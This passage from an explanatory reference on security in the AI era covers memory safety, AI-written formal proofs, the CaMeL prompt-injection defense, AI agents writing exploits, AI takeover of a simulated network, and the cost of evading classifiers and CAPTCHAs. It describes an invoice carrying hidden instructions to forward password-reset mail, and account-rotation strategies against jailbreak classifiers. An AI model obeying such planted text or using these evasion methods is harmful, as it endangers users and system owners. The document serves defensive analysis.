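In C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Attackers use these memory errors to steal data or take over the program. Rust, a memory-safe language, prevents these errors in ordinary code. Its compiler rejects programs that could use a piece of memory after releasing it, and a running program stops if it tries to read past the end of a list.

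Rust's memory safety guarantee has exceptions. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly. Many Rust programs also call older libraries written in C, which the Rust compiler cannot check either. The compiler could also have a bug, although attackers can find flaws much more easily elsewhere.

Google's Android operating system is the best-known large test of memory-safe languages. Google began writing much of Android's new code in them and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. In November 2025 Google reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time.

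The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share didn't shrink just because other kinds of flaws became more common. Google also estimated that Android's Rust code had less than a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. That estimate is based on a single vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust. With only one case, the true rate could be more than five times higher, though it would still be hundreds of times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison also somewhat overstates Rust's advantage because people have had many more years to find flaws in the C code.

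Google caught that one Rust vulnerability before release. It would have been hard to exploit anyway, because Android's hardened memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, would have covered this gap in the structural control by turning the error into a crash.

Google argued that it didn't need to rewrite all of Android, which would have been extremely expensive. Bugs are concentrated in new code because people find and fix the old ones over time, so writing new code in a different language removes most of the problem. That argument is weaker now that models can search old code cheaply, as they did with PHP and Windows.

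Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes. React2Shell and wp2shell were flaws in JavaScript and PHP code, and both languages already protect programmers from memory errors. Of the three emergencies of 2025 and 2026, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only PHP2Shell, because the PHP interpreter is written in C.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification can give old C code a similar guarantee without a rewrite. Someone states a property precisely, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and proves mathematically that it holds for every input the statement covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

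The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core that controls everything else on the machine). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about two lines of C per person per working day, a pace few software projects could afford.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, showed that formal verification has become much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, so Google's fuzzers were already testing them (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

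The project reused the fuzzing tests, which are small programs that pass inputs to a library and check for crashes. OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software automatically converted each test into a formal statement that no input up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. Claude then had to prove each statement.

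A valid proof covers every possible input up to 64 megabytes, while a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them because their number has more than 150 million digits. OpenNET reports that while working on the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the widely used library libexpat.

Claude can make mistakes in a proof without weakening the result, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and forces the AI to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). Claude is therefore an automated searcher too, and it has an advantage over most attackers. A defender can stop searching after finding one valid proof, but still has to worry about the next bug after fixing one.

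The guarantee is narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope as 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor. The proof doesn't cover functions that the tests never reach, even if an application calls them. The test programs are also single-threaded, while many real applications do several things at once and can fail because of the order in which those things happen.

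Most servers use x86 processors instead of RISC-V. Compiling the same source code for x86 produces a different program, which the RISC-V proofs don't cover. But a memory error in the source would usually affect both versions, so the proofs are still good evidence that the x86 versions are sound.

In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a proof that covers the behavior of a complete x86 program running on Linux. The two companies, which used AI models guided by experts, believe it is the first of its kind. Like Anthropic's proofs, theirs deals with compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip says x86 is harder to model than RISC-V. The work is also much smaller in scale, covering one program rather than 123 libraries.

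OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. People wrote the seL4 proof at about 10,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. That comparison exaggerates the achievement, because machine-written proofs can be needlessly long and the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than the one people proved for seL4, which is that the kernel does what its specification requires.

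Someone also has to choose which property to prove, and checking the proof doesn't reveal whether they chose the right one. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but warns that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean very different things by "formally verified".

Logic bugs are hard to rule out by proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. In the bookkeeping error behind wp2shell, for example, WordPress paired a request with the wrong check and kept running normally, so a proof that it never crashes would have held while attackers took over the site. To prove that the flaw was absent, someone would first have had to specify that each request must pass its own check.

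A proof can go further when there is a written specification to check the code against. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. Few web applications have a specification nearly as exact.

No outside team seems to have reported attacking the verified libraries. Sending more malformed inputs to the proved entry points would not help an attacker, who would do better to look for an unproved function, a logic bug, or a difference between the real processor and the proofs' model of it.

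### CaMeL and the email assistant

A language model has no built-in equivalent of the parameterized query, so an AI assistant that reads email needs a boundary outside the model. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a design that provides such a boundary.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email Priya the total from the accountant's latest invoice. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the invoice telling the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to a stranger. A system built like CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

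1. A planning model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, but no email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total, looks up Priya's address in the user's contacts and sends her the total.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and fetches the invoice.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total.
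4. The interpreter labels the total with its source and the people who may see it. Anything calculated from the total gets the same labels.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient and the labels against a security policy.

Even if the hidden instruction completely fools the second model, that model can only return a value. The program has no line that forwards messages, and nothing in the invoice can add one. As in a parameterized query, the untrusted text can only supply a value in a fixed command.

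CaMeL limits what an attacker can make an assistant do, but it doesn't guarantee that what the assistant reads is true. The attacker can still change the value that fills the gap. If the hidden text causes the second model to report $9,000 instead of $900, the assistant will carry out its plan correctly and send Priya the wrong number. An assistant that summarizes a hostile web page could also produce a false summary.

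The policy matters most when untrusted data affects where something goes. If the user asks the assistant to reply to whatever address the invoice gives, the plan takes the recipient from a source the attacker controls. The policy can block the email, which makes the assistant less useful, or ask the user to approve it.

Asking the user to approve dangerous requests has the same weakness as filtering. It relies on someone recognizing an attack, so repeated attempts help the attacker. If a busy person wrongly approves one dangerous request in a hundred, an attacker who can trigger such requests repeatedly needs 100 on average, which may take only a few weeks of malicious invoices.

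Labels can also miss information that leaks indirectly. If a program sends a message only when a bank balance is above $10,000, the recipient learns that the balance is above that amount even though the message doesn't contain it. Blocking every such leak would also block many ordinary programs that choose what to do based on private data.

CaMeL costs more to run than a single model, and someone has to write policies for each tool. It also works poorly for tasks whose plan depends on what the assistant reads. "Do whatever the accountant asks in her last message" is a reasonable request to a human assistant, but CaMeL cannot plan the task before reading the message. Basing the plan on the message would again let attackers control the assistant's actions through text it reads.

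Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses, but none of them fixes the plan in this way, so their results aren't evidence against CaMeL. Their search would also be a poor test of CaMeL, because rewording an injection hundreds of times could change the value that the second model returns but could never add a step to the program. A serious tester would look for bugs in the interpreter, policies that permit too much, and tasks in which the attacker needs only a false value.

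### Seven protections in three hours

A January 2026 experiment shows what happens when defenders leave the capability in place and add layers of hardening around it. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) asked AI agents using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. An AI agent had found the flaw for Heelan, so there was no public exploit to copy.

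Heelan set six tasks with different goals and combinations of protections, and ran each agent ten times. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 completed all six tasks and Opus 4.5 completed four. Most successes took less than an hour. The limit of 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5, was enough for every task except the hardest.

In the hardest task, GPT-5.2 had to write a chosen piece of text to a file. The defenses included random memory placement, memory that cannot run as code, two checks on the order in which a program's instructions run, and an operating-system sandbox that prevented the program from starting a command shell. Heelan had also removed QuickJS's built-in file functions. The agent succeeded in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens at a cost of about $50. Heelan, who was running four agents at once, puts the full cost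 closer to $150.

Together, the seven protections raised the cost of an exploit from tens of dollars to perhaps $150. Combining them didn't multiply the difficulty, probably because the agents could test their progress against one protection at a time. The agents also turned the original flaw into a way to read and change the program's memory, which makes random placement much less useful.

Heelan cautions that the same agents might fail against a major browser, because QuickJS is far simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and has less than a tenth as much code. Heelan also notes that the agents found no new general way to break any of the protections. They used known weaknesses and gaps in how people deploy the protections, as human experts usually do.

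The sandbox held up better than the headline result implies. It stopped the program from starting a shell, and the successful exploit never started one. The exploit worked because the operating system still let the program write files. Removing the file functions from QuickJS had made that permission harder to use, but the program still had it. A sandbox that also blocked writing files would have forced the agent to find a flaw in the operating system or in the sandbox itself.

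Writing QuickJS in a memory-safe language instead of C would have helped even more, because that version would probably not have contained the flaw that all the exploits needed.

Heelan concludes that the number of tokens attackers can pay for, rather than the number of skilled people they employ, will soon limit their ability to write exploits. Replacing people with tokens requires a place to practice and a fast, reliable way to check whether an attempt worked. Exploit writing has both, because an attacker can run the target privately and see immediately whether the expected file appears.

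Heelan thought the QuickJS results were much less informative about breaking into a live network, where one careless action can alert the defenders and end the operation.

### Zero Energy

Later that year, the AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models took over the network without human help. Unlike earlier test networks, this one had no planted weak route.

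*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional research company with separate networks for its corporate, management and research systems. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The defenses included software that detects attacks on individual computers, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

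Each model started on a computer that could reach the research network but had no login details for it. Its only instruction was to recover a stored form of the network's main administrator password, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
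| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this network, which puts its true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network took five months to build, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to headlines that compared the two times, since building a test and passing it are different tasks. Nobody has published how long human attackers would need.

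GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though a version of that model had found wp2shell for $25 in model fees. The institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Still, the defenses stopped this model, released in July, and failed every time against its successors. A defender who tested them in the summer would have badly overestimated their strength by November.

Besides trying known techniques, the successful models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier networks. A defense that relies on attackers not knowing a technique is weak against a model that can work it out during the attack.

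The test was in several ways easier than a real break-in. The institute turned off OpenAI's safeguards, and Zorz reports that no person or AI system was responding to alarms. The machines also lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in.

Two of the network's structural controls were also missing or broken. A router misconfiguration let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into any of the outer machines, which the separation between networks should have prevented. WAPP's allowlist failed similarly when attacks changed a page's address so that the rule for numbers never applied.

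The other was Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets where even an attacker with control of the main operating system cannot read them. The institute had turned it off because it didn't work well inside the simulation. It might have closed some attack routes, but it doesn't cover the central database in which Windows networks store password data for every account.

The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on layers of ordinary hardening, but weak evidence about a network whose structural controls work. Thesis9 reports that in the next version the institute plans to start some runs outside the network and others from a machine that the attacker already controls, which will help to distinguish the two cases. If the models succeed only from the inside, the boundary is blocking attacks from outside.

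With a response team, defenders might have caught many of the runs before they finished, because the median run lasted 15 hours and experiments on protected services can set off alarms. To stop the fastest run, they would have had to act within five hours.

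## How stronger AI attackers are likely to change the choice of defenses

Zero Energy's defenses were out of date within months. Most organizations keep software and firewalls for years, so they have to choose defenses with the attackers of 2028 or 2030 in mind. The main inputs to the search model are the price and speed of each attempt, how much the searcher learns from it, how fast defenders deploy rules and updates, and the cost of rebuilding a system so that the attack no longer works.

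### Faster, cheaper and better attempts

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the security tasks that AI models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten professional security experts for comparison and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

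If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 8 months, it will be 64 times greater in four years. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will be about 1,200 times greater. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warns against reading its curve as a prediction, and its test is nearly too easy to measure the newest models, which almost always complete even the longest tasks. Models have also progressed quickly at attacking whole networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network built by AISI, and by December two models had taken over a hardened one.

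Attempts are also getting cheaper, partly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best of them matched the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. A long attack run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Short tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus and 28 cents each with DeepSeek.

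Criminals already use cheap models at scale. GreyNoise reconstructed a campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents running a DeepSeek model against PaperCut, office print-management software. The agents compared the vulnerable version with the fixed one, wrote exploits and tested them on a private copy. They broke into a real victim just under four hours after starting from an empty workspace. The next day they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds, and the total eventually reached 395 organizations in 48 countries.

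No one seems to measure each year how much attackers learn per attempt. But the PaperCut attacker clearly tried to learn. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes recovered files that sorted failures by type, handled retries and saved the project's progress.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers a longer period using figures from Google's security company Mandiant. The average time from the disclosure of a flaw to an attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. By 2025, attacks came seven days before disclosure on average. The negative average reflects attacks on flaws that the public didn't yet know about, so it is weak evidence of how fast attackers can turn a fix into an attack. The trend began before AI agents existed, and Ezra and Zhang think AI mainly changes how many attackers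 can work this fast.

### How quickly defenses arrive

Firewall rules can reach every customer within minutes or hours, as Vercel's thirty-minute updates did. Software updates take much longer and have been getting slower. According to Verizon's 2026 breach report, quoted by Eclypsium, organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days from different data. Attackers are quicker. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

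*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyzes more than a billion repair records and concludes that defenders are working harder than ever but still falling behind. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the typical organization faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) counts roughly 1,093 flaws in Microsoft's November 2026 updates, the second month in a row above 1,000, and attributes the growth to AI.

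### A firewall rule with no limit on attempts

Consider the ModSecurity rules that Amouei and colleagues attacked. About one blind guess in 14,000 got through, and each request took 0.74 seconds, so a bypass took an average of 2.9 hours to find. Suppose the defender notices each bypass as soon as the attacker uses it, and replaces the rule after a fixed delay *R*. If the next bypass then takes an average time *T* to find, the attacker has a working bypass for a share *R*/(*R* + *T*) of the time:

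| Attacker | Average search | Share of time with a bypass, new rule in 30 minutes | New rule in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 2.9 hours | 15% | 81% |
| 10 times faster | 17 minutes | 63% | 98% |
| 100 times faster | 1.7 minutes | 95% | 99.8% |

To get back to 15% against the fastest attacker, the defender would have to replace each rule within 18 seconds or write rules that are 100 times harder to bypass. This calculation slightly overstates what defenders would need to do, because Vercel's bypasses became harder to find as the company added rules. But few defenders notice a bypass as soon as an attacker uses it.

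Learning can help an attacker as much as speed does. Amouei and colleagues' guided search saved as much time as sending blind guesses 100 times faster would have. An attacker with both advantages would find a bypass in about a second.

### A classifier that bans accounts

With a ban after 20 alarms, AISI's 660,000-query attack on Anthropic's classifiers would use up about 16,500 accounts, assuming half the queries set off an alarm. Suppose the attacker starts at 10 queries a minute and can open 100 accounts a day:

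| Attacker | Time to send the queries | Accounts used | Time to open the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 46 days | 16,500 | 165 days |
| 10 times faster | 4.6 days | 16,500 | 165 days |
| 100 times faster | 11 hours | 16,500 | 165 days |
| Original speed, but needing 100 times fewer queries | 11 hours | 165 | Under 2 days |

The supply of accounts limits the speed of the attack here, so an attacker gains nothing by sending queries faster but gains a great deal by learning more from each one. A company with this kind of defense should therefore worry less about query speed than about how much attackers learn from each refusal and how easily they can get new accounts.

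### What happens when a bypass can be reused

Websites often try to block bots before they can open an account or log in. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven paid puzzle-solving services and eight AI browser agents against four widely used systems for telling people from bots. These four systems are enumerative too, since they judge visitors by their resemblance to known people or known bots.

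Puzzles offered little protection. All seven services beat Google's reCAPTCHA v2 in every trial, and prices across the puzzle types ranged from 10 cents to $5 per thousand. The services did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visit a score from 0 to 1 instead of showing a puzzle. They passed the usual threshold of 0.5 only 23% of the time on average.

Ousat and colleagues then tested the same AI agents with different browser setups. With a fresh browser, or with Chrome signed in to a new Google account, every agent scored 0.1. With Chrome signed in to an account that had a history of ordinary use, successful runs scored between 0.7 and 1.0. In a larger test, four language models running in two agent programs completed 710 of 800 logins. All 710 scored at least 0.9, and the other 90 failed because the agent didn't finish the form.

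A trusted account therefore turns a cost per attempt into a cost the attacker pays once. If obtaining the account costs *F* and running the agent costs *c* per attempt, the average cost over *n* attempts is

*c* + *F*/*n*

Suppose an account with a convincing history costs $100. If the site bans it after 20 attempts, the account adds $5 to the cost of each attempt. If the attacker can use it for 100,000 attempts, it adds a tenth of a cent. The cost of a universal jailbreak is spread over its uses in the same way.

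Ousat and colleagues made 100 attempts with each combination, on their own test sites, so the experiment doesn't show that one account would keep working for 100,000 uses. Google might stop trusting an account that logs in all day. Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to a particular device, so that an attacker can't move it to another machine. That would be closer to a structural control, though an attacker could still buy devices.

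### The case that filters will soon buy almost no time

Pessimists about filters can point out that an attacker who sends attempts ten times faster and needs ten times fewer of them finishes 100 times sooner. Defenders' response times, which depend on people noticing an attack, testing a fix and scheduling its installation, have improved much less. Writing rules faster doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and Mandiant's figures suggest that attacks on such flaws are now common.

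Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec argues in Coker (2026), *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, that organizations should move beyond patching and assume attackers will exploit their systems. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

This argument is convincing for a public web form that anyone can query without an account. It is weaker where failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. The PaperCut campaign also supports the argument less than its speed suggests, because the company had published its security advisory four days before the attacker started work. A firewall rule written in those four days could have protected organizations that were slow to update.

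### The case for delay and exposure

Supporters of filters argue that they can help even if attackers eventually get past them. A mass attacker may move on when one target resists, and a determined one has to produce activity that defenders can detect. GreyNoise found that Cloudflare's firewall stopped the PaperCut agents at least once. It also found that the agents gained full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organizations, though the attacker didn't follow up every break-in.

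*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's finding that automated AI attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Because of these traces, even a filter that eventually fails can give useful warning. AI attackers may learn to be quieter, but they would usually have to make fewer attempts or spread them over a longer time, losing some of the speed that makes them dangerous.

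But a person or a program has to act on the warning. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time attackers spent inside a network before being detected rose from 11 to 14 days. The PaperCut agents' fastest route from first access to full control took five minutes. A filter that only writes to a log will be nearly useless against an attacker that fast. A filter can still stop the attack if it can automatically disconnect a machine or suspend an account, but it will sometimes cut off legitimate users.

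### The case that AI helps defenders as much

OpenAI said in July 2026 that its tests suggested GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It said this gave defenders a chance to strengthen their systems, but that the chance "may narrow as offensive capabilities improve". OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it was explaining why it should sell the model widely.

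The advantage narrowed quickly. According to the same document, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without help, but by December GPT-6.2 Astra had completed such attacks in every run on Zero Energy. However, no one was responding to alarms on that network, and defenders have better models too. Claude wrote proofs for 123 libraries that would have taken far too much work to write by hand. Defenders who can use the best closed models also have several months before open-weight models catch up.

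OpenAI also trains AI attackers against its own systems. One of them, GPT-Red, looks for new prompt injections. On a test of known prompt injections in search results and tools, GPT-5.1 resisted 42% and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91%. Like other fixed tests, this one is less useful for predicting how the models would do against new attacks.

A fix protects only the people who install it, which is a bigger problem for this position. Attackers can also study the published fix, as the PaperCut agents did. If AI doubles the number of fixes and organizations install them no faster, those organizations could end up less safe. The Center for Internet Security adds that backlogs have already forced some bug-reporting programs to close, including the one for the file-transfer tool curl.

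AI should help defenders most where the software's maker can update every copy itself, as with a web browser or a cloud service. Filters will probably stay useful longest on account-based services, which can penalize attackers for failed attempts. They are likely to lose their value first on open web forms.

### Systems that nobody can rebuild

Stronger AI attackers are a reason to rebuild more systems with structural controls, and AI will make the programming much cheaper. But writing code is often only a small part of the cost of rebuilding, although good figures for the total are hard to find. A hospital that replaces the software controlling a scanner has to confirm that the new version does everything the old one did, including things nobody wrote down. It may also need the manufacturer's cooperation, a regulator's approval and time with the scanner out of use. If the manufacturer has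 closed and the source code is lost, the hospital may have to replace the machine.

A single company could once fix much of this problem. Ezra and Zhang recall that Microsoft paused work on new Windows features for two months to focus on security, and in 2004 released an update that turned on a firewall by default. Today's exposed systems come from thousands of suppliers, and millions of installations get no support. In the fall of 2026, attackers hit supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer received updates and whose weaknesses had been public for months.

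Organizations can also install updates too late. The WannaCry attack of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix, and it disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The median time to install a fix is 43 days in Verizon's data, so many organizations would still be exposed to an attack 59 days after a fix's release, and AI agents need less than a day to mount one.

Owners can sometimes put a structural control around an old system without changing it. For example, a refrigeration controller could sit behind a small device that sends temperature readings out and lets no commands in. An attacker on the internet could try any number of exploits without reaching the controller. The owner would lose remote maintenance, and the device wouldn't stop someone who had already broken into the shop's internal network. If the owner can't give up remote maintenance, the next best choice is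 an allowlist of a few correctly formed commands, which is practical because machines, unlike people writing comments, need to send only a few kinds of message.

### Dangerous advice

Some harms don't depend on a separate capability that a designer could remove. CaMeL can stop an AI assistant from sending an email, but when someone asks for help making a weapon, the answer itself is harmful. The knowledge needed to answer overlaps with ordinary chemistry and biology, so removing all of it would also make the assistant less useful to students and doctors.

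Keeping the most dangerous material out of a model's training data is the closest thing to a structural control. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked well for open-weight protein models and did little damage to their other abilities. But the protection might not last if someone downloads the model and trains it further. A company that keeps its model private can control further training, so the protection may last longer there.

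Companies can also limit the most sensitive capabilities to people they have vetted, as OpenAI does in biology and cybersecurity. Nobody else can then use those capabilities unless someone steals or shares a vetted account. Companies will have to keep relying on classifiers and bans for the remaining users.

Even a perfect classifier on a closed model only delays the harm until an open-weight model can give the same advice, because nobody can force a person to run a classifier on their own computer. AISI's estimate of that delay, four to seven months, covers only cyber ability and may be wrong for biology. A delay of that length could still be valuable if governments used it to tighten control over the materials and equipment an attacker would need.

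### Forecasts to 2030

The probabilities below are this reference's own judgments, made in December 2026. Each deadline is the end of the year shown.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public study shows an AI agent bypassing a current commercial web firewall, at the vendor's recommended settings, in under an hour and for under $100 | 2027 | 85% | No such study appears |
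| AISI reports that an open-weight model has solved Zero Energy or a range it considers at least as hard | 2027 | 75% | AISI publishes no such result |
| A government institute reports that an AI model took over a simulated network with active defenders in at least half its runs | 2028 | 75% | No institute reports this, or the best model stays below half |
| AISI reports no leading AI model whose biological safeguards withstood its full search for a universal jailbreak | 2028 | 65% | AISI describes such a model |
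| Verizon's 2029 report shows organizations fully fixing fewer than half of the flaws known to be under attack | 2029 | 80% | The share is 50% or higher |
| PHP, nginx or OpenSSL ships a standard x86 release with a machine-checked proof that no network input can cause a memory error | 2030 | 65% | None of the three has such a proof |

The firewall forecast requires little more than researchers have already done. Guided searches took minutes in 2021, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced all of Hacktron's bypasses once it had the rules and a place to test its attempts. The main uncertainty is whether anyone will run the test under these conditions and publish the cost.

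If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one should be able to solve Zero Energy by the middle of 2027. The probability is only 75% because AISI found a wider gap on long attacks than on short tasks, developers could stop releasing their best models, and AISI might not test the right model in time. If the forecast comes true, attackers will be able to use a model this capable without an account that a company could ban.

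Active defenders would make Zero Energy much harder, but models have improved so quickly that two years still seems long enough for them to complete it. AISI has said it is adding active defenses to its tests. The forecast could be wrong if AI-run defenses improve just as fast and isolate the attacker within seconds. That would strongly support the view that filters remain useful because they expose attackers.

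The forecast about biological safeguards is the least certain of those due by 2028. AISI had broken every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and its attackers will have better models. But the time it needed had risen from minutes to hours, and Anthropic's production classifier survived its last bounty program. A company that combined such a classifier with strict account limits might resist AISI's attacks, especially if AISI had to use ordinary accounts.

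For Verizon's figure to reach 50%, organizations would have to nearly double the share of flaws they fix while the number of flaws keeps growing. AI agents that test and install updates could make that possible, and the forecast leaves a 20% chance that they will. Old equipment will keep the figure lower as long as its owners keep using it.

Proving a whole server program safe on x86 is a much bigger job than Anthropic's proofs for small test programs. But four years is a long time at the current rate of progress, and all three programs are important enough to attract funding for the work. If this forecast fails, the most likely reason is that developers will have rewritten the risky parts in a memory-safe language, which would remove most of the same flaws without a proof.
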